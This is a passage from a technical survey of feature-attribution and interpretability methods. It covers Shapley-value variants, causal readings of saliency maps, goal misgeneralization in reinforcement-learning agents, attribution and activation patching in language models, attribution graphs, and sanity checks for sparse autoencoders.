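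Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, learn an ordering of a network's components by optimising a loss that the user specifies. They point out that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, since only the order of the scores matters and their total is arbitrary. They also regard the method as the kind of direct approach that Bilodeau and colleagues called for. However, a method the theorem doesn't cover can still predict badly, and an ordering trained to preserve one behaviour may not help with questions about another.

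A more modest approach is to test one consequence of a map. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, take the inputs that a map selects and estimate how often the prediction stays the same when a few randomly chosen inputs join them. By a standard result in probability, estimating such a frequency to within ε, with a chance of error of at most δ, takes

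N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. For an error of 0.1 and 90% confidence, that is 150 runs of the network, regardless of its size or how the method produced the map. The guarantee covers only random additions of the kind sampled, so a prediction that survives 95% of them could still change when one particular input is added.

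## When can a score be read as a cause or a reason?

If someone paints over the ball in a frame of Breakout and the logit for "left" falls, painting over the ball caused the fall. The output depends only on the network's weights, memory and input, so changing the input and rerunning the network is a controlled experiment that gives the same result every time. On an interventionist account of causation, one variable causes another if some deliberate change to the first would change the second, so the ball's pixels are a cause of the logit. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) builds an attribution method on this idea, treating the network as a causal model and scoring an input by its average causal effect on the output.

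An occlusion score therefore measures a causal effect, and a gradient measures the effect per unit of a very small change. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values average many such effects, so usually no single experiment on the network would produce the score. Sarpong and Commey list "Feature i caused the prediction" among the claims that no standard method supports without strong assumptions about how the data arose. That seems too strict for a claim about the network alone. If replacing one input reverses the prediction, that input caused the prediction, relative to the replacement. Problems arise when people use the score to support a broader claim than the experiment tested.

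### Inputs that vary together

Suppose a network computes f = x₁, and a second input x₂ has always equalled x₁ in the data. Both average 0, and both are 1 now. Shapley values require the output when only a set S of inputs is known, and there are two common ways to fill in the rest:

conditional: v(S) = average of f over cases that share the known values

interventional: v(S) = average of f with the known values set by hand and the rest drawn as usual

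| Known inputs | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional and interventional averages differ only when x₂ alone is known. Every case with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1, so the conditional average is 1. Setting x₂ to 1 by hand leaves x₁ at its usual average of 0, so the interventional average is 0. Averaged over the two orders of adding the inputs, the conditional scores are (0.5, 0.5) and the interventional scores are (1, 0). The conditional version therefore gives half the credit to x₂, which the function does not use.

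Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used interventional ones as an approximation that is easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional average is the right quantity and that attempts to improve the approximation make it worse. Seeing that x₂ is 1 is evidence about x₁, but setting x₂ to 1 is not. They separate the numbers fed to the algorithm from the features of the real person or object, so the only causal fact they need is that the inputs cause the output. Sarpong and Commey miss this point when they describe the argument as relying on a correct causal graph.

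Shapley's axioms don't settle the dispute, because they apply to the table of values v(S), in which x₂ does make a difference under the conditional version, and not to the function f. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that the many ways to turn a model into a game give different scores, so the proof that Shapley values are unique for a given game doesn't determine which scores to use.

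The main objection to interventional values is that they require running the model on inputs that never occur, such as x₁ = −1 with x₂ = 1. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* describes this as splicing data points together, and accepts it only when the features are independent. Splicing does no harm in the example because f ignores x₂, but a large network could respond to a spliced input in almost any way.

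Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and observational scores depends on whether the user wants to explain the model or the data. To illustrate explaining a model, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's features to their average values one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked features by interventional score. But in a logistic regression, a feature's interventional score equals the fall in the log odds when that feature is set to its average, so no other ranking could have lowered the predicted risk further.

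Their example of explaining data used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes and fitted a model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 because they also gave credit to the dropped genes. This helps a biologist choose which genes to test next, but it could mislead an engineer into thinking that the model uses a gene it ignores. In Pong, the enemy paddle's height almost always matches the ball's, so conditional scores would credit the ball even if the agent never used it.

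Chen and colleagues found another use for that behaviour. They predicted deaths among 25,535 people from four features that did not include body mass index, and the conditional scores still gave body mass index some credit. Because a model can rely on a feature indirectly through others, an auditor could look for the same effect with a feature that the law forbids the model to use.

Correlated inputs can still cause problems for interventional scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* tested the interventional setting of a popular SHAP program on models retrained with two correlated features. When the features had equal causal effects, the setting did nothing to stop their ranking from flipping between models.

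### Changing the form and changing the person

In this debate, "interventional" means changing a number that the network receives, which is a different experiment from changing the person or object behind the number. Suppose x₁ is income and x₂ is education, again with f = x₁. If education raises income, giving someone more education also raises x₁ and therefore the output. Causal Shapley values include this indirect effect. They would be (0.5, 0.5) if x₂ causes x₁ and (1, 0) if x₁ causes x₂, even though the function and the data are the same. *Null importance* (2026) similarly argues that the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on how v(S) is defined.

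The outcome can change too. *CAS* (2026) contrasts the target of SHAP and LIME with that of a study of treatments:

f(x) − f(reference)

E[ Y(a₁) − Y(a₀) | X = x ]

The upper line is a difference between two predictions. The lower line is the expected difference in a real outcome Y, such as whether a cancer returns, between treatments a₁ and a₀ for patients like this one. An input can strongly affect the prediction without affecting the outcome. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that in many prediction problems the target causes the features. For example, a network might diagnose flu from a patient's temperature. Lowering the recorded temperature would change the diagnosis, but cooling the patient would not remove the virus.

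*CAS* therefore requires assumptions that no attribution method can check by running the network. The treatment must be well defined, treated and untreated patients must be comparable once the analysis adjusts for recorded features, and patients of each kind must have had some chance of receiving either treatment. The comparability assumption probably did not hold for the bladder cancer model, since sicker patients had received stronger treatment.

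### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

Philosophers call cases like the two redundant ball cues overdetermination. A standard example is a prisoner shot by two marksmen at once. Either shot was sufficient for the death, so neither was necessary. For a network, an input is necessary for a decision if changing that input alone would change the decision. It is sufficient if keeping it fixed guarantees the same decision however the other inputs change.

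Shapley values can't always tell these apart. Suppose two inputs are both 1 and the baseline is 0:

| Output is 1 when | Shapley values | Fall when one input is removed | Rise when one input is added to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either input is 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Both inputs are 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The reason is visible in the formula for two inputs:

φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1, 2}) − v({2}) ]

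The difference v({1}) − v(∅) measures the effect of input 1 alone, a kind of sufficiency, while v({1, 2}) − v({2}) measures what is lost when input 1 is removed and input 2 remains, a kind of necessity. A score of 0.5 can come entirely from either difference.

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) links LIME and SHAP to sufficiency, and links counterfactual explanations, which look for small changes that reverse a decision, to necessity. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) proves that v(S) measures sufficiency, meaning how often the decision stays the same when the inputs in S are fixed and the rest vary. But a Shapley value averages differences in v(S), and the formula shows that some of those differences measure necessity. Occlusion is easier to classify, because removing one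 input directly tests whether it was necessary.

Some scores are designed for overdetermined decisions. Mothilal and Tan give the example of a model that outputs yes when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. With all three inputs at 1, the total is 0.6. Removing x₁ reverses the decision, while removing x₂ alone leaves the total at exactly 0.5. But x₂ would make the difference if x₃ were absent, which makes it an actual cause in the sense used in the philosophical literature. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a responsibility score, which is 1 if changing the input alone reverses the decision and ½ if one other input has to change as well. Here x₁ scores 1, and x₂ and x₃ each score ½. In the table above, each input would score ½ when either is enough and 1 when both are needed, so this score does distinguish the two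 functions.

Mothilal and Tan tested how often highly ranked inputs are necessary or sufficient. For 200 cases from each of three datasets about income and credit, they searched for changes that would reverse the model's decision. On German credit data, changing only one of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest reversed the decision less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing the features outside the top three almost always reversed it. On all three datasets, keeping a top feature fixed rarely prevented a reversal.

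The comparison is a demanding test of the attribution methods. The German data have 20 features, so the search could change 17 features in one condition and only one in the other. The sufficiency test was also strict, because fixing one feature had to keep the decision the same under any combination of changes to the rest. Mothilal and Tan also report that higher-ranked features were generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones, with one exception. The rankings therefore carried some information about necessity, but the feature ranked most important was not necessarily decisive.

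Often inputs determine a decision only as a group. Watson and colleagues studied a network that wrongly labelled the text "read book forget movie" as a positive review. Keeping "read", "forget" and "movie" was enough to preserve the mistake, and replacing any one of them with the word "plate" corrected it. A separate score for each word would not show that the mistake depended on all three together.

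### A cause in pixels and a cause in objects

An agent's logit for "left" might simply count the bright pixels in the left half of the screen. If a bright ball is there, painting it out lowers the logit, and an occlusion map correctly marks the ball. But the ball matters only because it is bright, since a bright square of the same size would have had the same effect and a dark ball would have had none. Philosophers make the same point with a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a scarlet tile, calling the scarlet the cause is too specific, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson tile too.

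To show that an agent responds to the ball as a ball, an experimenter has to change the ball's pixels while keeping it a ball, and also replace it with a different object whose pixels are as similar as possible. The Atari experiments that moved walls and enemies did part of this. Watson and colleagues recommend describing the input in a few meaningful parts before scoring it. For spam emails, they replaced the full text with about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line, and treated each part as a variable that could be changed.

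Scores for such parts are easier to read but may leave out what the network used. If an experimenter only removes the whole ball, the result can't show that the network was using the ball's upper edge. The network might also use texture, or a faint pattern spread over the screen, that doesn't belong to any of the chosen parts.

Zednik (2019) argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that explanations at different levels can all be legitimate, whether they cite weights, a learned representation, an object or an intention. Which explanation is useful depends on who is asking. A refused loan applicant can use an explanation about income, while an engineer maintaining the system may need one about internal variables. Neither can assume that evidence at one level also holds at another.

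### Four questions behind "why"

Zednik adapts his framework from David Marr, who studied vision and separated the goal of a computation from the algorithm that carries it out and the hardware that runs it. For a trained policy, "why did it do that?" can mean at least four things:

- What moved this output?
- What computation produced the output?
- Why did training produce that computation?
- What is the policy aiming at?

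Input scores are direct evidence only of what moved the output. They can't identify the computation that produced it, since a method that satisfies implementation invariance gives the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function, however they are wired. Hilton and colleagues had to edit a network's internal features to learn what those features did.

Finding out why training produced a certain computation requires changing the training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* did this for the CoinRun agents that ran past a moved coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, so the fixed position was part of the explanation. Chance can also affect what an agent learns. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to reach an object in a simplified maze,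 and found that changing only the random seed could change whether an agent later preferred the object's colour or its shape. A saliency map of one trained agent cannot show this effect, because it contains no information about agents trained with other seeds.

People most often read a policy's aim into a map. Suppose, for example, that a maze has chests that each take one key to open, and that two imaginary policies navigate it. One aims to collect keys for their own sake, and the other aims to open chests and collects keys as a means. When the agent has no key, both policies take it to the nearest one. Erasing that key from the frame changes the agent's route under both policies, so their occlusion maps could be identical. The policies behave differently only once the agent holds enough keys for every chest.

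*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a maze like this, in which agents were rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the experimenters switched to twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Some spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys they were carrying.

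*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a testable definition of intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if a different action would be just as good for the agent, provided that outcome were still guaranteed. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. He would still burn down the garage if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction was a side effect.

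For the maze, this suggests making the chests open by themselves. A policy whose goal is open chests then has no reason to fetch keys, while one whose goal is keys still does. Unlike altering the pixels, this experiment changes what the actions lead to. The result can mislead, because a policy with fixed weights that has never seen a chest open by itself may keep fetching keys even if its goal is open chests. The behavioural version of Ward and colleagues' definition assumes an agent that adapts well to such changes.

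Even within one agent, a map of one output can suggest the wrong aim for the behavior that another output controls. The CoinRun agents had a separate output that estimated the state value. Its gradient map marked the wall at the end of the level at least as strongly as the coin, and its estimates were high near the wall whether or not a coin was there. When the experimenters let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 trials, even though the map and the estimates suggest that it was trying to reach the wall. It ran past the point where its value estimate was highest.

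### Causes that are not reasons

"Reason" can also mean justification. A hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray can cause a network to report a disease, but it is not a reason to believe that the patient has it. A shadow on the lung may be an excellent reason for the diagnosis, even if the network relied on the tag instead.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites a survey in which clinicians described explanations as a way to justify their clinical decisions, but argues that current methods are generally not reliable enough for this. Even a perfectly faithful map could show that the network used a shadow, but the clinician would still need medical evidence that such shadows indicate the disease.

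### The case for partial causal information

Defenders of attribution scores can reply that causal knowledge is rarely complete. A fire investigator who finds a short circuit has learned something, even without listing the oxygen and the dry timber. Mothilal and Tan concede that real models rarely have explanations that are both necessary and sufficient in every situation, and propose reporting the fraction of situations in which each condition holds. By that standard, an occlusion score from one frame is limited but sound evidence, enough to refute the claim that the network ignores the occluded region.

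Scores also help researchers decide what to test. A frame of 80 by 80 pixels contains more than 20 million pairs of pixels, too many to test one by one. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues stepped through games that their agent lost and used attribution to look for the objects that had raised or lowered its estimate of success. When they later edited the network, the results supported several of the labels they had given its features. This is a strong argument for using scores to find hypotheses, provided somebody then runs the experiments. Atrey and colleagues found that published work on game-playing agents rarely did so.

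### What a causal claim has to specify

The claim "the agent went left because of the ball" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that painting the ball black, while leaving the agent's memory unchanged, usually makes "right" more probable than "left" in frames from the agent's own games where the ball is in the lower half of the screen. This version specifies a variable, an alternative value, an outcome and a range of situations, and changing any of them changes the claim.

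The variable here is the ball's image in the current frame, and its alternative value is a black patch. Moving the ball to the right in that frame might have a much larger effect, because it would give the network contrary information instead of only removing information. The ball's position in the game is a different variable, and changing it would also alter later frames.

The outcome is the choice of right over left. An experimenter who recorded the final number of points instead would be testing a claim about performance. Watson and colleagues observe that explanations usually contrast what happened with a particular alternative, such as left here. A loan applicant, for example, is more likely to ask why her credit score is below 700 than why it is exactly what it is.

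A cue's probability of necessity depends on the range of situations considered, even when everything else stays fixed. Suppose either of two cues is enough to make the agent go left, and each appears independently in half of all frames. In a single frame that shows both, neither cue is necessary, so each has a probability of necessity of 0. Across all frames that show a given cue, the other is missing half the time, and the given cue is necessary only then, so its probability of necessity is 0.5.

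## Do the same problems arise in language models?

A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens (words or pieces of words). It takes a text as input, assigns a logit to every token in its vocabulary, and picks the next token according to the resulting probabilities. That token becomes part of the model's next input, much as moving the paddle in Breakout changes the next frame.

Researchers attribute a model's output either to the words of its prompt or to parts inside the network. For an internal part, they can copy its value from one run of the model into another, measure how the output changes, and compare that effect directly with the part's gradient-based score.

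### Scoring the words of a prompt

The model turns each input token into an embedding, a long list of learned numbers. To explain a response y to a prompt x, an experimenter can keep the response fixed and explain its log-probability:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares its own scores with those of five established methods on six models. One of these methods multiplies each number in a token's embedding by its gradient, then adds up the results to get one score per token. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the embedding, but no other word's embedding is that close. Changing "good" to "bad" is a jump, like the cannon's whole-pixel steps in Space Invaders, so the gradient at "good" may not predict the effect of the change.

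Removal methods can be applied to language models, but they often leave broken text. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" produces an ordinary sentence, while deleting "film" produces "The was not good", the kind of text that rarely appears in training. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) guards against a related artefact, in which the alteration leaves an incomplete sentence just before the word the model has to predict. ReAgent, another of the methods in the six-model comparison, replaces each token with plausible alternatives. That keeps the text natural, but replacing "Paris" with "Rome" changes the information instead of removing it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes training the model on masked contexts, so that it has already seen such input when an experimenter masks a token.

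### What the recent tests of token scores find

The model's memory complicates removal tests. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) picks out the sentences of a prompt that supposedly produced a sentence of the response, and then measures

gap = F(response to those sentences alone) − F(response to the prompt without them)

where F is the new response's agreement with the original sentence. Whichever method chose the sentences, removing them had a limited effect, because models can write plausible text from what they learned in training. If a passage states that Canberra is Australia's capital and the model already knows it, either source is enough, as with the two redundant ball cues. A passage with an invented answer would separate them, since only a model that used the passage would repeat it.

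The measure of agreement has a weakness of its own. One version of F uses a classifier that decides whether the new text supports, contradicts or has no bearing on the original sentence, and then drops the "no bearing" option:

F = e^(support) / (e^(support) + e^(contradict))

Suppose the classifier gives an irrelevant response logits of −1 for support, −3 for contradiction and 5 for no bearing. F is then 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, which looks like strong agreement.

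Some tests also reward a method for giving larger scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies this problem in tests that use a token's score as its probability of staying in the prompt. If one method scores three tokens 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and another scores them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the two agree on the tokens' relative importance. But the first keeps 60% of the tokens on average and the second keeps 20%, so the first will usually preserve the response better. The paper addresses this by controlling how much of the prompt each method keeps.

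In long responses, attribution scores can miss delayed effects, where part of the prompt influences the answer through text the model wrote earlier. Suppose a prompt says that Tom has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 2, and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12" before answering "10". The answer may depend directly on the "12" and on the "2" in the prompt, so a map of direct effects would then give "3" and "4" almost no credit. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) introduces CAGE, which also traces influence through the tokens the model has already written. If "12" has a direct share of 0.6 in the answer and depends equally on "3" and "4", each of them gets 0.3.

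CAGE beat the direct scores in all 40 deletion-style tests on two sets of questions, by 11% on average and 30% at most. On mathematics problems, the average improvement across four models was 16%. The gains were consistent across five base methods, but they are relative, and a deletion test still depends on how the model responds to damaged prompts.

A written explanation can misstate even an accurate score. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that explains attribution maps in ordinary language and checks the statements against the scores. The check confirmed 59 of 68 statements about gradient maps, 56 of 61 about Integrated Gradients and 66 of 75 about occlusion. The paper calls this agreement faithfulness, but the check compares text with scores, so it can't establish that the scores describe the model.

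### Swapping activations between two runs

A standard task for studying a model's internal parts uses sentences such as "Then John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". A second prompt swaps the names, which makes "John" correct. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on both prompts, copies the activation of one component from the second run into the first, and lets the later layers recompute. The component might be a neuron or an attention head, which moves information from one token to another. If the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" falls from 3 to 1, the patch had an effect of −2.

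This intervenes on the network, and its result is exact for that component, that pair of prompts and that output. Like occlusion, it can miss redundant parts, and it takes a lot of compute. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in the model Chinchilla 70B, and each would need its own run.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward runs and one backward pass. If M is the output, a the component's present activation and δ the change the swap would make, then

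measured effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimated effect = δ · (slope of M at a)

The estimate is a relative of gradient times input, applied inside the network with the other run as the baseline. It therefore fails in the same way when a unit is saturated. Let M = min(1, a), and let the component's activation be 2 in one run and 0 in the other:

| Activation before | Activation after | Measured effect | Slope before | Estimated effect |
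|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The slope at 2 gives an estimate of zero, and the slope at 0 gives an estimate twice as large as the true change. Integrated Gradients, applied to a single component, averages the slope along the way from 2 to 0. The average is 0.5, and 0.5 × −2 gives the true change of −1. However, this needs a separate series of backward passes for each component, so much of the saving in computation is lost.

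### How close the estimates come

Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching missed important components in two cases. In the first, an attention head, which divides its attention among tokens with a softmax, gives nearly all of it to one token. The softmax is then almost flat, so its slope is almost zero. They recompute the softmax exactly and use slopes only for the layers after it. In the second case, a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its total effect is 1. If the indirect effect is estimated at −9.9, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.1. To break up these cancellations, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates.

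Even without these fixes, attribution patching found important components with less computation than the alternatives tested. The paper recommends using it as a first filter, then applying exact patching to the highest-scoring components. This second step catches false alarms but not the components that the estimate missed.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) measured the agreement on 100 pairs of name prompts. In GPT-2 Large, the correlation between gradient-based estimates and measured effects was 0.006 for the outputs of the MLP layers, the blocks that process each token separately. Replacing the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) raised the correlation to 0.956, with the same number of passes through the network. Their version of LRP treats attention weights and some other quantities as constants, which evidently helped more than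 it hurt here. This improvement was an extreme case. LRP's advantage was generally larger for MLP outputs and the running total that layers add to than for attention.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a common benchmark and used four tasks and five models to compare ways of finding the components and connections that matter most for a task. Attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to mask did best. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) had already described how researchers apply the same gradient estimate to connections. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested the LRP-based version on the benchmark with Llama 3.1 and reports that it also works well for connections between large modules.

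Doing best in a comparison is compatible with large errors. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, took the five components with the largest measured effects and expressed the average error of their estimates as a percentage of the range of measured effects. Over 14 combinations of model and task, the error ran from 7% to 69%. They correct the estimate with second derivatives, collected in a table H:

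corrected effect = δ · slope + ½ δᵀHδ

For M = a², with a swap from 1 to 2, the plain estimate is 2, the correction adds 1, and the total is the true effect of 3. In the saturated example the second derivative is 0 as well, so the correction adds nothing. Splitting the swap into five steps and taking new slopes at each one gives −0.8, much closer to the true −1. These are some of their results on real models:

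| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

The correction works well for names in two of the three models, but it barely helps when the model has to recall a fact. The contrasting version of each factual prompt used a random replacement token, which could make the swaps unusually large. That can't fully explain the result, because a number-comparison task also used random tokens, and the five-step correction still cut Llama's error on that task from 19.51% to 6.51%.

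Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the response of later layers rather than to the patched component. Correcting with the component's own curvature increased the errors to more than 750%. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved the head up to 12th.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the fact that many errors on a prompt are in the same direction. They measure a small, representative sample of components exactly and add the median error to the estimates they haven't checked. If five sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.4, they raise every unchecked estimate by 0.02, and the outlier doesn't affect the correction. They use the remaining computing time to exactly measure the components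 with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates.

Errors also recur from one prompt to the next. Corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in estimates of a component's average effect by 75% to 79% on factual prompts. But they raised the error by 52% for Qwen2.5 on the name task. This is probably because the researchers had measured each component mostly on prompts where its estimated effect was large, and its errors there may differ from its average error. A user who skips exact checks on new prompts couldn't tell whether the corrections had reduced the error or raised it.

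### Checking an attribution graph on the original model

Single neurons are hard to label, so researchers often attribute outputs to learned "features". A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that imitates the original model's MLP layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. An attribution graph links the features active on one prompt, with arrows showing how strongly each one drives the others and the output. Error nodes represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups have worked together to replicate and extend this research, according to Neuronpedia, a site for sharing such work.

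The graph describes the substitute model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a match between the substitute's outputs and the original's can't establish that the graph also describes the original, since two different mechanisms can give the same answers in every test. Intervening on the original model is a partly independent check. For example, a graph might show a "Texas" feature between "the state containing Dallas" and the answer "Austin". When an experimenter replaces that feature with "California" in the original model, the answer changes to "Sacramento". If the substitute misdescribed the computation, it would tend to predict changes that don't appear.

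The team that introduced these graphs in 2025 tested them more broadly. On 20 prompts, it removed each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72 for the sizes of the effects, ignoring their signs. This somewhat overstates the graphs' accuracy. When attention patterns are held fixed, one feature's direct effect on another almost has to match the graph, which computes it from the same fixed weights. Only the indirect effects test the graph's accuracy, and the predictions were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse many layers later. The team also found that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

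*DifFRACT* (2026) ran a similar test on the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell], again removing features in the unmodified model, and reported comparable agreement. The comparison is rough because the tests were not identical.

An intervention also needs a control, since changing any group of features might disturb the output. In the study of the explanation-writing tool, intervening on traced features and paths changed output probabilities substantially more than random baselines did. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a stricter control: a random set of features from outside every labelled group, with the same number in each layer as the labelled set. A difference between the effects of the two sets then can't come from the number of features or their depth in the network.

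Other scores measure how much of a graph runs through error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence from prompt to output that travels entirely through features. The completeness score is more lenient and measures the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports that open reproductions on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B reached about 0.8 and 0.95. Both scores measure coverage, so a graph could score high even if its arrows were wrong.

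Coverage can also fall sharply for the behaviour a user most wants to explain. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited one fact in a model and kept the old transcoder. Over 20 trials, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, while completeness fell by only 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about neighbouring facts. A developer who fine-tunes a model and reuses its transcoder may therefore get good scores on most prompts but a poor graph for the behaviour that changed.

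### Features found in random networks

The labels on such features need testing too. A sparse autoencoder, a simpler relative of the transcoder, rebuilds a layer's activity x from a few active features:

x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ, with most zⱼ equal to 0

Here dⱼ is a feature's direction and zⱼ is its strength. To grade features automatically, one language model describes the texts that activate a feature, and a judge uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. Accurate predictions are supposed to mean that the feature is interpretable.

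In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of the original randomisation tests to this procedure. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings the trained and random networks had similar interpretability scores, and in the largest model their curves overlapped. The scores did drop to about chance when the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

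A random network can score well because it still responds to the same word consistently. One feature from a randomised Pythia was active on the word "small", so its activity was easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but not in random ones, so the trained features differed in a way that the usual scores didn't capture.

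Heap and colleagues raise the possibility that a sparse autoencoder correctly describes the simple computation a random network performs, much as a map full of edges may correctly describe a random image network. They don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Earlier researchers had found that interpretability scores differed between trained and random one-layer models, and that autoencoders extracted far more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues' result may therefore depend on model size and on language, where single words already carry much of the meaning.

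Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder. In their headline comparison, restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. This is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than it appears, because the baseline that came closest overall left its features plenty of room to learn. Their directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its start, whereas two unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2B, the main model in the study, would typically have about 0.02.

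Directions that stayed completely random are a fairer control, and the gap between them and the trained autoencoder was larger. The share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. In one setting, concept detection still matched the trained autoencoder, at 0.70. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence that directions were learned, but editing and reconstruction scores partly distinguish trained directions from random ones.

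Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%, so design matters, but the variance explained could not be used to tell which design had recovered more. Mueller and colleagues found that autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons for locating the variables a model uses in a task.

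Heap and colleagues recommend randomised models as a standard baseline, along with measures of how abstract a feature is. Korznikov and colleagues propose their restricted autoencoders as a minimum test for new designs. They note that the same procedure would work for transcoders but have not tried it. If a partly random transcoder's graphs predicted the effects of interventions as well as a fully trained one's, successful interventions would still support a graph's arrows, but they would be poor evidence that its features are the units the model computes with.
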